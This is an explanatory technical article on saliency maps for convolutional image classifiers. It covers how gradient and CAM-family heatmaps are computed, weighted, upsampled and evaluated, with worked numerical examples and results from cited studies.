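# Saliency maps for convolutional networks: how they are made, sharpened and tested, and what is proved about them

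## What a saliency map is and what a convolutional network computes

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image, meant to show how much each place in the image mattered to a neural network's answer. These networks are mostly convolutional networks, which take in the pixels of an image and return a number, called the class score, for each kind of thing they can recognise, such as a gazelle, a fire engine or a harbour seal. Computing the scores from the pixels takes millions of multiplications, and hardly any of the numbers involved means anything on its own. People who have to rely on the answer therefore want some evidence of what it was based on. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that a correct label is not enough in fields such as medical imaging, autonomous perception and industrial inspection, because a user also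 needs to know whether the network used meaningful evidence or a shortcut in the background.

### From pixels to feature maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a family of networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In VGG, each grid measures 224 by 224.

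The basic part of the network is the filter, a small block of weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image has 27 weights, nine for each colour. The network places the filter at one position, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the result into one cell of a new grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The finished grid is the filter's feature map, also called a channel. Because the weights stay the same, a filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner also detects it everywhere else. VGG's first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps. Each filter in the next layer covers all 64 maps at once, and the last convolutional layers have 512 filters each.

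After each convolution, a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without nonlinear steps like this, a stack of convolutions would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels, with the same weights for every image, leaving little for saliency maps to show.

The grids also shrink as they pass through the network. A filter of width k on a grid of width n, with q rows of zeros around the edge ("padding") and a step of s cells between positions ("stride"), gives a feature map of width ⌊(n + 2q − k)/s⌋ + 1. VGG uses k = 3, q = 1 and s = 1, which keeps the width at 224. It shrinks the grids by max-pooling, which divides each feature map into windows of 2 by 2 cells and keeps only the largest value in each. Five rounds reduce the width from 224 to 7. ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image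 Recognition*, shrinks its grids mostly with convolutions of stride 2, through widths of 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. It also adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which creates a path around the convolutions. In both networks a cell of the last grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which is why maps made at that depth look coarse.

### Two ways to get from feature maps to a score

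VGG flattens its last 512 feature maps into one list of 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers and feeds it to three fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. The first of these layers needs a matrix of 25,088 by 4,096 weights, about three quarters of all the parameters in the smallest VGG. This matrix takes up almost 400 megabytes, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

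ResNet ends with global average pooling. It replaces each feature map by its mean and passes the means to a single linear layer. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed the averaging step as a replacement for fully connected layers, partly because those tend to overfit and partly because an average is less sensitive to shifts of the input. If A_k(p) is the value of feature map k at cell p, and N is the number of cells (49 here), the score of a class is

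y = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_p A_k(p)

with one weight w_k per feature map and a constant b.

The choice of ending affects any saliency map made from the network. With global average pooling, a response of a given strength in a feature map contributes the same amount to the score whichever cell it is in. The sum also splits into one contribution per cell, and the CAM methods, which build a saliency map as a weighted sum of feature maps, began from this split. With flattening, the same response can raise the score in one cell and lower it in another, and some cells can have no effect on the score, so no single weight per feature map describes how the network uses it.

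### The gradient and the simplest saliency map

The gradient of a class score is the list of its rates of change: for each pixel value, how much the score rises or falls per very small change in that value, with everything else held fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a saliency map with a short argument. Suppose that the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, y = w·x + b. Then the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A convolutional network is nothing like a plain weighted sum, but close to any particular image x₀ one can approximate it by one:

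y(x) ≈ y(x₀) + g·(x − x₀)

where g is the gradient at x₀. The gradient takes over the role of the weights. A colour pixel has three entries in g, and the map keeps the largest of their absolute values:

L(p) = max over red, green and blue of |g(p, colour)|

The score here is the raw one, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A class's probability can rise merely because another class's score falls, so a map of the probability would mix up pixels that raise the class's own score with pixels that lower another's.

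Whether it helps to drop the gradient's sign depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background yields a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background yields a positive one, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ordinary photographs, but the sign carries information for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data.

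Computing the map takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, needs only one pass from the score back to the pixels. Each kind of layer has its own rule. A convolution sends the gradient back through its own weights, flipped. A ReLU passes the gradient where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the cell that held the largest value and zero to the other three.

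The map measures the relative change in the score "if we change a particular pixel by an infinitesimal amount", as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts it. Larger changes can have different effects. For example, the score y = 1 − max(1 − x, 0) rises with x up to x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. This is usually called saturation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among the basic defects of the gradient map. Another defect is the lack of completeness, which means that the map's values do not add up to the class score or to its difference from some reference score.

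### Why the map looks noisy

On a real photograph, the gradient map is mostly speckle, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues call the match between these pixels and the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". They recognized that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, but suspected that the gradient fluctuates under tiny changes to the image. To check, they gradually added a small, fixed pattern of random noise to an image and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at that pixel changed a great deal.

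For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11, because differentiating a sine wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves more generally that taking the gradient of a classifier amplifies the fast-varying parts of the function relative to the slow ones. "Fast-varying" here describes how the output changes with a pixel's value, not fine detail across the image.

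The way networks shrink their grids is a separate source of fine detail in the gradient. Max-pooling sends the gradient to only one cell in four, and a tiny difference between two values can decide which, so the gradient forms a broken checkerboard. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the fine-grained component of the gradient layer by layer in a ResNet and found that it jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling made a clear difference. When they removed the fine detail, the gradient still predicted small changes in the score nearly as well. This evidence suggests that much of the speckle comes from the architecture and has little to do with what the network has learned.

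A test in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) bears on whether the remainder is informative. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random noise 10 pixels wide. The patch could not help with the task, and accuracy hardly changed, but the trained network's gradient on the patch was not zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, which seems right if one reads the map as a ranking of useful evidence. But the map was correct as a record of the gradient, since a nonzero gradient means that the score depended slightly on the random pixels.

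The question is still open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the network or only the limits of the method. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) treats pooling as the likely reason that gradient maps of convolutional networks perform poorly.

### Mass, and the three questions behind one heatmap

Whatever the method, the result is a value L(p) for each place p. The sum of these values is the map's mass, and the share of the mass in a region R is

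share(R) = Σ_{p in R} L(p) / Σ_{all p} L(p)

If a map is equally bright everywhere, an object covering a fifth of the image gets a share of 0.2, which is a useful baseline for any reported result. The formula needs non-negative values. Otherwise, a total of 3 inside the region and −2 outside would give a share of 3. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced the measure as "relevance mass accuracy", with the annotated object as R. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) adopted it to detect bias.

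A high share on the object indicates a good explanation only if the network bases its decision on the object. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025), which uses the same ratio, states this assumption explicitly. If the network relies on the background, an accurate map gets a low mark. People use heatmaps to learn where the object is, what the network used, or what would change the score. Agreement with the object's position is called localisation, and agreement with what the network used is called faithfulness.

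The first saliency maps were used to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although they had trained their network only on image labels, not on bounding boxes. They expected the map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the map's brightest pixels as seeds and a colour-based segmentation program to find the rest of the object. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on bounding boxes.

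Planting a shortcut in the training images can separate where an object is from what the network uses to classify it. Birchfield (2026) gives an example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes with working code that an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction. The task was to tell cats from cars in small photographs, and every car in the training set had a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the upper left corner. The trained network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones. On the marked images, the gradient map peaked inside the square 96.0% of the time, compared with zero for a network trained without squares. Such a map is useless for locating the car but shows very well what the network used. On clean images, the peak still fell in that corner 56.0% of the time. This makes most sense as an answer to the third question, since white pixels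 there would have pushed the score towards "car".

All three questions come up in *On Thin Ice*, a study of harbour seals by Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025). They trained a detector, a network that draws a box around each animal and gives each box a confidence score, on 1,974 drone images from Glacier Bay in Alaska. They wanted evidence that ecologists could trust before relying on the detector's counts. To check position, they compared heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes. With LayerCAM, a CAM method, about 68% of the brighter pixels lay inside the boxes on average (a count of pixels, not a share of mass), but the figure varied widely from image to image. When the detector mistook a patch of black ice for a seal, the heatmaps lit up over the ice, showing the source of the mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest training on more pictures of black ice to correct it.

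For the third question they altered the image itself, and the result depended heavily on how they altered it. Masking the most important patches in and around a seal made the detection disappear in 97% of cases, but blurring them did so in only 21%. A masked seal is unlike anything in the training images, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar picture rather than the loss of the seal, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

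## Choosing the score and the weights of the feature maps

The pixel gradient picks up noise on its way back through the network's many layers. CAM methods stop at a deep layer, usually the last one that still has feature maps, and build the saliency map from those. They multiply each feature map by a weight, add the products cell by cell and set negative sums to zero:

L(p) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(p) )

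Here A_k(p) is the value of feature map k at cell p, and α_k is its weight for the class. The ReLU removes cells that count against the class. Software then usually rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation (upsampling). Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and found that most differ in how they set the weights, which layer they use and how they test the map. The weights depend on which output of the network one chooses to explain.

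### Weights from the classifier and from gradients

The original method, CAM, takes its weights from the classifier. A network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer already has a weight w_k for each feature map and class, and CAM sets α_k = w_k. This takes almost no computation beyond the forward pass that classifies the image. CAM does not work for VGG, which flattens its feature maps instead of averaging them.

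*Grad-CAM* (2016) lifted this restriction. Write g_k(p) for the gradient of the class score with respect to cell p of feature map k. Grad-CAM's weight is the mean of these gradients over the N cells:

α_k = (1/N) Σ_p g_k(p)

Computing the gradients takes one backward pass, which can stop at the chosen layer. The method works at any convolutional layer of any differentiable network. It is less clear why the mean is the right summary of the gradients. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, suspect that it was carried over from the pooling step in the networks CAM was designed for. In a network without that step, the mean needs some other justification.

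*Grad-CAM++* (2017) aims at objects that Grad-CAM covers only in part. It ignores negative gradients and gives each positive one its own factor:

α_k = Σ_p a_k(p) · ReLU(g_k(p)), with a_k(p) = g_k(p)² / (2 g_k(p)² + g_k(p)³ S_k)

where S_k is the sum of feature map k. The squares and cubes stand in for second and third derivatives. As Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out, this substitution holds only if one passes the class score through an exponential first. *FD-CAM* (2022) objects that higher-order derivatives may be unstable to compute. With the substitution, though, the formula needs no more passes than Grad-CAM, and it simplifies: a positive gradient g contributes g/(2 + g·S_k), which can never exceed 1/S_k. Large gradients therefore count for little more than moderate ones. No weight can be negative either, so a feature map that speaks against the class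 is never subtracted.

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, derived their weights from two requirements. The first, sensitivity, is that the values a feature map adds to the saliency map should sum to the drop in the class score when one sets that feature map to zero. The second, conservation, is that the whole saliency map should sum to the class score. They proved that if ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, the score equals the sum of gradient times activation over all cells and feature maps, plus a remainder that comes from the constants in later layers. If one neglects this remainder and the way it and the gradients change when a feature map disappears, both requirements lead to the weight of their method, XGrad-CAM:

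α_k = Σ_p A_k(p) g_k(p) / Σ_p A_k(p)

The XGrad-CAM weight is also an average of the gradients, but cells where the feature map is more active count for more. Fu and colleagues measured the terms that the derivation neglects on 1,000 images. These terms were small on average in the last spatial layers of five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101, but large in early layers, so the derivation supports XGrad-CAM only in late layers.

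Draelos and Carin gave up the single weight per feature map altogether. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation in each cell before it sums over the feature maps:

L(p) = ReLU( Σ_k g_k(p) A_k(p) )

HiResCAM multiplies each feature map by its gradients cell by cell, which takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin argue that a single weight per feature map can only keep the map's pattern or turn it into its negative, even when the gradients differ from cell to cell. They also compare the method to regression. In a model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the coefficients describe the model in general, while the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are the contributions to one particular prediction. LayerCAM also multiplies gradients by feature maps cell by cell, but discards negative gradients first.

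### Four cells worked through

Take a single feature map of four cells, with 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. The linear layer behind it has weights 1 and 1 for the top row, 0 and 0 for the bottom row, and no constant. The score is

y = 1·4 + 1·2 + 0·3 + 0·1 = 6

and the bottom row has no part in it. Because the layer is linear, the gradient at each cell is simply that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients and gets (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. XGrad-CAM weights them by activation and gets (4·1 + 2·1 + 3·0 + 1·0)/(4 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. In Grad-CAM++, each of the two positive gradients contributes 1/(2 + 10), which makes 1/6 in all. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient.

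| Method | Multiplier | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1/6 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.5, 0.17 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.6 | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.8, 0.6 |
| HiResCAM | 1, 1 / 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Once the values are rescaled to a maximum of 1, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM all give the same picture, with 40% of the mass in the bottom row, which the network does not use. Any positive weight on a single feature map would give this picture. XGrad-CAM's map adds up to exactly 6, the class score, but it still highlights the bottom row. With hundreds of feature maps, the weights do matter because they set how much each map contributes, but each map still contributes its whole pattern. HiResCAM leaves the bottom row empty, and Draelos and Carin prove that it never highlights locations the network does not use when one linear layer follows the feature maps.

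Averaging can also erase a map. If both bottom weights are −1 instead of 0, the score is 4 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 2, but the four gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM returns a blank map. HiResCAM gives 4 and 2 on top and −3 and −1 below, and after the ReLU only the top row remains.

### Why the methods often agree

Many current networks end with global average pooling, which makes most of this choice irrelevant. The class score then depends on feature map k only through its mean, which is weighted by w_k, so the gradient g_k(p) is w_k/N at every cell. Grad-CAM's mean and XGrad-CAM's weighted mean of these equal gradients are both w_k/N, and HiResCAM multiplies each cell by the same number. All three maps therefore equal the CAM map divided by N, and rescaling removes the N. In the four-cell example, a pooling layer with w = 4 would make every gradient 1 and the score 10. All three methods would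 then return 4, 2 on top and 3, 1 below, which is correct because every cell would contribute to the score.

Grad-CAM++ is an exception. Its weight becomes w_k/(2 + w_k·m_k) for a positive w_k, where m_k is the mean of the feature map, and zero for a negative w_k.

Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with this ending. To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, they had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step. The architecture of a standard ResNet makes these methods produce the same heatmap, so their agreement is not evidence that the heatmap is reliable.

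The agreement between Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM depends on taking the feature maps from just before pooling. Cai notes that this is usually not the output of the last convolutional layer, because a normalization step and a ReLU come in between. On a ResNet-18, Cai measured the average share of the predicted class's probability that was lost when the network saw only the highlighted part of each image. With feature maps from just before pooling, the loss was 18.7% for all three methods. With the output of the last convolutional layer, it was 20.0% for Grad-CAM, 21.5% for HiResCAM and 48.4% for XGrad-CAM. XGrad-CAM's loss is probably so high because its weights are divided by the sum of each feature map. Before the ReLU, a feature map can hold negative values, so its sum can come close to zero, and the weight can then become very large or change sign.

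### Weights from forward passes

Gradients can vanish where the score has levelled off, and some deployment software does not provide them. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, gives the formats ONNX and OpenVINO as examples. Several methods therefore avoid gradients by changing something and running the network again.

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, remove one feature map at a time. If y₋ₖ is the score with feature map k set to zero, the weight is the relative drop:

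α_k = (y − y₋ₖ) / y

Measuring how much the score drops when a feature map is removed can detect a map whose gradient is zero only because the score has levelled off. In the four-cell example, removing the only feature map lowers the score from 6 to 0, so its weight is 1 and the saliency map again highlights the unused bottom row. Under global average pooling, the drop is w_k·m_k, the classifier weight times the mean activation. A feature map's activation then counts twice, in its weight and in its own values, so the result differs from CAM. When a single linear layer follows, XGrad-CAM's weight is the same drop divided by the sum of the feature map's values, which avoids the double counting and needs no extra passes through the network.

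Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, go back to the image. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, scale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it, so that only the parts where the feature map is active stay visible. The score of this masked image gives the weight:

α_k = y(x · H_k) − y(x₀)

where H_k is the enlarged feature map and x₀ is a reference image, by default all zeros. In the version that Pham gives, a softmax across the feature maps follows. It has a large effect. All weights become positive, so again no feature map can count against the class, and a feature map whose masked image scores 2 points higher than another's gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight. The choice of reference image no longer matters, because subtracting the same number from every entry leaves a softmax unchanged.

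Both methods need one forward pass per feature map, so the last layer of VGG takes 512 passes and that of ResNet-50 takes 2,048. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) calls Ablation-CAM simple and fast, while Fu and colleagues call it quite time-consuming. Fu and colleagues are right when it is compared with gradient methods. Cai reports that, for a ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Grad-CAM takes 30 minutes and Score-CAM more than 32 hours. At over two seconds per image, Score-CAM is practical only for small numbers of images.

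Recipro-CAM, as Pham describes it, goes through the cells instead of the feature maps. For each cell, it keeps the values at that position in every feature map, sets all others to zero, runs the rest of the network and writes the resulting score into that cell of the saliency map. A 7 by 7 grid needs only 49 of these partial passes, however many feature maps there are. In the four-cell example, the scores are 4, 2, 0 and 0, the same as in HiResCAM's map.

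Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses neither gradients nor scores. It arranges the feature maps as a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map, and finds the mixture of columns that captures the most variation, the first principal component. The coefficients of that mixture serve as the weights α_k. This takes one forward pass and a matrix decomposition. The calculation doesn't use the class, so the map is the same for every class. *CAManim* (2023) shows an image in which Eigen-CAM highlights the dog when the chosen class is the cat. A user could switch to the second component, but would already have to know which component belongs to which animal. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count it as a strength that the map is robust to classification errors in the fully connected layers. This robustness is useful for finding objects, but it makes the method unsuitable for explaining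 why the network made an error.

### Which score to explain

Every formula so far takes a score y as given. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score for the pixel gradient, and most CAM methods do the same. But features that raise one class's raw score can raise other classes' scores just as much. In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Cai found that Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer when the target was the raw score, but not when it was the probability.

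Cai's paper also proves how the two maps are related. Let M_c be the Grad-CAM map for the raw score of class c before the ReLU, and P_c the probability of that class. The probability rises at the rate P_c(1 − P_c) with the class's own score and falls at the rate P_c·P_j with the score of a rival j. Grad-CAM's weights are linear in the gradient, so the same combination carries over to the maps:

map for the probability = P_c Σ_{j≠c} P_j (M_c − M_j)

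The same holds for HiResCAM. The probability map thus combines the differences between the class's own map and the maps of its rivals, with the most weight on the most probable rivals. Anything the boxer contributes equally to both classes cancels out.

The formula also shows that the probability fails as a target when P_c is close to 1, because every other P_j is then close to 0 and the whole map shrinks towards zero. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 recognized an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, but only the raw map highlighted the animal, not the probability map. In exact arithmetic, rescaling would undo the shrinkage. In single precision, which networks usually use, such a probability rounds to exactly 1, and the term that contains M_c can become zero.

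Cai therefore adds the two targets together and explains y_c + ln P_c, which gives the map

M_c + Σ_{j≠c} P_j (M_c − M_j)

This cannot vanish when the prediction is confident, but it then does little to separate similar classes. At P_c = 0.99, the rival classes have a total weight of 0.01, so the result is nearly the raw map.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, fix the strength of the comparison instead of leaving it to the probabilities. They explain the difference from a similar class d:

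y_c − γ·y_d, which gives the weights α_k = α_k(c) − γ·α_k(d)

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary method. The default is γ = 0.6, with an average taken over the three most similar classes. Suppose that one cell has the value 5 in the maps of both classes, and another has 3 for class c and 0 for class d. The raw map for class c is brighter at the first cell. With γ = 0.6 the values become 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 0 = 3, so the second cell, which distinguishes the classes, is now brighter. The subtraction has to come before the ReLU, because the ReLU removes the maps' negative values.

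Their example is two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. Grad-CAM on a photograph of a grosbeak gives almost the same map for both classes, centred on the blue body. The comparison moves the map to the wings, where the species differ. It requires only the classifier's weights for the grandala class, not a picture of a grandala. It also works with Score-CAM, by subtracting γ times the similar class's score for each masked image.

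Zhang and colleagues masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much further the probability of the right class fell than that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this gap rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 when the map was made from the difference between the two classes. They designed this measure to reward what their method aims at. On a standard deletion test, which measures only the right class, the result was 0.076 against 0.079 on the same dataset (lower is better) and identical on two others, one of birds and one of cars. This pattern should be expected, because the difference is better suited to explaining why the network answered "grosbeak" and not "grandala" than to showing what raised the evidence for "grosbeak", for which the raw score is suitable.

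One must also choose which class to explain. Many evaluations use the true label, but in practice one often has only the network's prediction, and an explanation is most useful when that prediction is wrong. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 misclassified a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" covered only the shark's tail. A map for the true label would not have shown what led to the mistake.

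### An account from game theory

The formulas above are mostly heuristics, and Cai tries to derive them from a single principle, the Shapley value. This is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the average increase in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Here the players are the cells, each with its values in all the feature maps, and the payoff is the network's score when the cells that have not joined are set to zero. An exact calculation for 49 cells would have to cover 2⁴⁹ subsets, about 560 trillion.

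The shortcut is to approximate the score by a linear function around the actual feature maps. Adding cell p then changes the score by Σ_k g_k(p) A_k(p), whichever cells were added before it, so its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is that same sum. This is HiResCAM before the ReLU. Replacing the gradients in each feature map by their mean gives Grad-CAM. Cai defends this averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy, while feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image. That is a reason to prefer smoother maps, but the resulting values are no longer Shapley values, except under global average pooling, where the gradients in each feature map are already equal.

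Adding second derivatives to the approximation gives new weights. On average, half of the other cells have joined before a given cell does, and the terms collapse to

value of cell p = Σ_k [ g_k(p) − ½ h_k(p) ] A_k(p)

where h is the table of all second derivatives multiplied by the feature maps. Software can compute this product with one extra backward pass, without building the table. Cai's ShapleyCAM averages the bracket over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with the gradient, and a variant uses it cell by cell. The run on 50,000 images took 40 minutes instead of 30.

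Suppose the score is the product of two cells with values 2 and 3, so y = 6. Either cell alone gives 0, so the Shapley values are 3 and 3. Gradient times activation gives 3·2 = 6 and 2·3 = 6, twice the Shapley values. With the correction, the second derivatives give h = 3 and 2, and the brackets become 1.5 and 1. Multiplying these by the activations gives 1.5·2 = 3 and 1·3 = 3, which are the Shapley values.

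ReLU networks, however, compute piecewise linear functions, not products, so within each piece all second derivatives of the raw score are zero. If the score is the smaller of the two cells, which a ReLU network can compute exactly, the Shapley values are 1 and 1, but gradient times activation gives 2 and 0, and the correction changes nothing. In such networks ShapleyCAM differs from Grad-CAM only because Cai's target includes the logarithm of a probability, whose curvature fades as the probability approaches 1. This probably explains why the measured gains are so small. On a ResNet-18, with feature maps from just before pooling, a composite quality score rose from 77.10 to 77.22, and the loss of probability fell from 18.73% to 18.71%. The account is more useful for understanding the older methods than for the new weights.

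A cell's Shapley value is the sum of its contributions through all feature maps, so the ReLU should remove negative values only after that sum. If a cell contributes +3 through one feature map and −5 through another, it counts against the class and should be dark. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ apply a ReLU earlier, to the gradients, and can leave such a cell bright. Cai tried the methods on the cat and boxer picture with the least likely class, the orchid "yellow lady's slipper", as the target. A good map should not concentrate on either animal. Cai concludes that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ tend to find the foreground whatever the class, which makes them good at localisation but doubtful as explanations.

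### Weights that adapt to the image

ADAPT-CAM is a recent weighting scheme that estimates its own settings for each image. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, object that earlier methods apply the same fixed settings to every picture. Their method takes the probability as its target and computes the weights in stages. It first reduces the influence of feature maps whose gradients change quickly, since a gradient is a poor guide there:

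a_k ≈ (1 + λ·Q_k/E_k)^(−r)

E_k is the sum of the squared gradients in feature map k, and Q_k measures the curvature, weighted by activation. At each cell, the method then multiplies a_k by the positive gradient and by the local contrast (how far the cell stands out from its neighbourhood), and it sums the results over the feature map. It ranks the feature maps by these sums and shrinks the weights of the lower ranks exponentially. The method sets λ, r, the neighbourhood size and the decay rate from the image's own activations and gradients.

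Sahar and colleagues report results for ADAPT-CAM on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. When the network saw only the highlighted part of each image, the probability fell by 19.1%, compared with 41.2% for Grad-CAM++, the next best method, and 54.1% for Grad-CAM. Cai reports a fall of only 16.9% for Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, also at the last convolutional layer but over all 50,000 images. The two studies must differ in some detail, such as how they mask the image, so the size of ADAPT-CAM's lead depends heavily on the set-up. In tests that remove or restore pixels step by step, its lead over the best rival was smaller than the margin of error.

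The adaptation seems to account for only part of the gain. On a DenseNet-121, r was nearly constant over 200 images, at 0.785 with a standard deviation of 0.007. In a separate run on 250 images, the probability fell by 10.9% with the full method. Fixing any one of λ, r or the neighbourhood size by hand increased that drop by 1.7 to 5.4 points, and removing the local contrast increased it by 7.5. The settings differed clearly between networks, so estimating them may be most useful for avoiding the need to tune the method for each new network.

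The last step of ADAPT-CAM again takes the common form, with one non-negative weight per feature map and a light blur. Gradients and contrast at single cells affect a feature map's weight, but not where its values fall. On the four-cell example, ADAPT-CAM would therefore still highlight the bottom row.

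## Working out how fine a map can be

Even with well-chosen weights, a CAM map can be too coarse for the question at hand. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist judging whether a skin lesion has an irregular border, which can be a sign of malignancy. A heatmap that highlights only the lesion's general area doesn't help with this. How much detail a map can hold depends largely on the layer it comes from, and much of this can be worked out before making the map.

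### From 50,176 pixels to 49 values

VGG and ResNet halve the width and height of a 224 by 224 pixel image five times, which leaves a final grid of 7 by 7. A CAM map made from that grid has one value for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, so it cannot show that an eye in one corner of a block raised the class score while an ear in the opposite corner did nothing.

Interpolation makes the enlarged map look finer than this. The usual method, bilinear upsampling, puts each cell's value at the centre of its block and fills the pixels in between with weighted averages of the nearest centres. For example, halfway between two centres with values 4 and 2, the value is 3. All 50,176 values are computed from the same 49, so upsampling makes the map smoother but adds no information.

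It also moves some of the mass. Suppose that one cell has the value 1 and all its neighbours are 0. With x and y as the distances from the cell's centre, measured in cells, the enlarged map around it is

L(x, y) = (1 − |x|)(1 − |y|)

for distances up to 1, and zero beyond. In each direction, three quarters of the mass stays within the cell's own block, so in two dimensions the block keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%. The other 44% spills over into neighbouring blocks, even though their cells were zero.

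The same formula explains the crosses and rhombuses that appear in some heatmaps. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, noticed these shapes in the maps of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and traced them to bilinear upsampling. Near the peak, the lines of equal brightness are almost exactly diamonds, and the slope changes abruptly along the horizontal and vertical lines through the centre. These shapes can appear even when nothing in the photograph resembles them.

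A trained upsampler can do more than interpolate. In a test on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), *FeatUp* (2024) enlarged the feature maps from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before making the CAM map. But the map's fine detail comes from the upsampler, and the classifier still worked with 14 by 14 positions.

### Why the maps come from deep layers

Earlier layers have finer grids. After two halvings, the grid still has 56 by 56 cells, each 4 pixels wide. But the feature maps at that depth respond to edges and textures, as Domeniconi and colleagues point out, and CAM maps made from them tend to be noisy and less specific to the class. A short vertical edge can belong to a gazelle's leg, a fence or a fire engine. Only later layers combine many edges into patterns that separate the classes.

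The calculation is also better justified at the end of the network. With global average pooling, each cell of the last grid contributes separately to the score. Many nonlinear steps lie between an early layer and the score, and the gradient describes their effect only for very small changes. So most CAM methods use the last layer despite its coarse grid, because its feature maps are more simply connected to the class.

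### What averaging the gradient removes

Grad-CAM loses further detail because it averages the gradient over each feature map. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) describe this loss geometrically in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. They arrange the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Averaging projects each column onto a flat pattern, with the column's mean in every cell, and drops everything that varies from place to place.

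Averaging a feature map's gradient over its cells keeps less of the gradient when it is concentrated in fewer cells. If the gradient has the same value in s of N cells and is zero in the others, the average accounts for s/N of the sum of squares, which is 4% for two cells out of 49. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM's averages never approximate the gradient table better than the best single spatial pattern, and do equally well only if that pattern has the same value in every cell. On real images the best single pattern accounted for 30 to 35% of the sum of squares, so averaging kept at most about a third.

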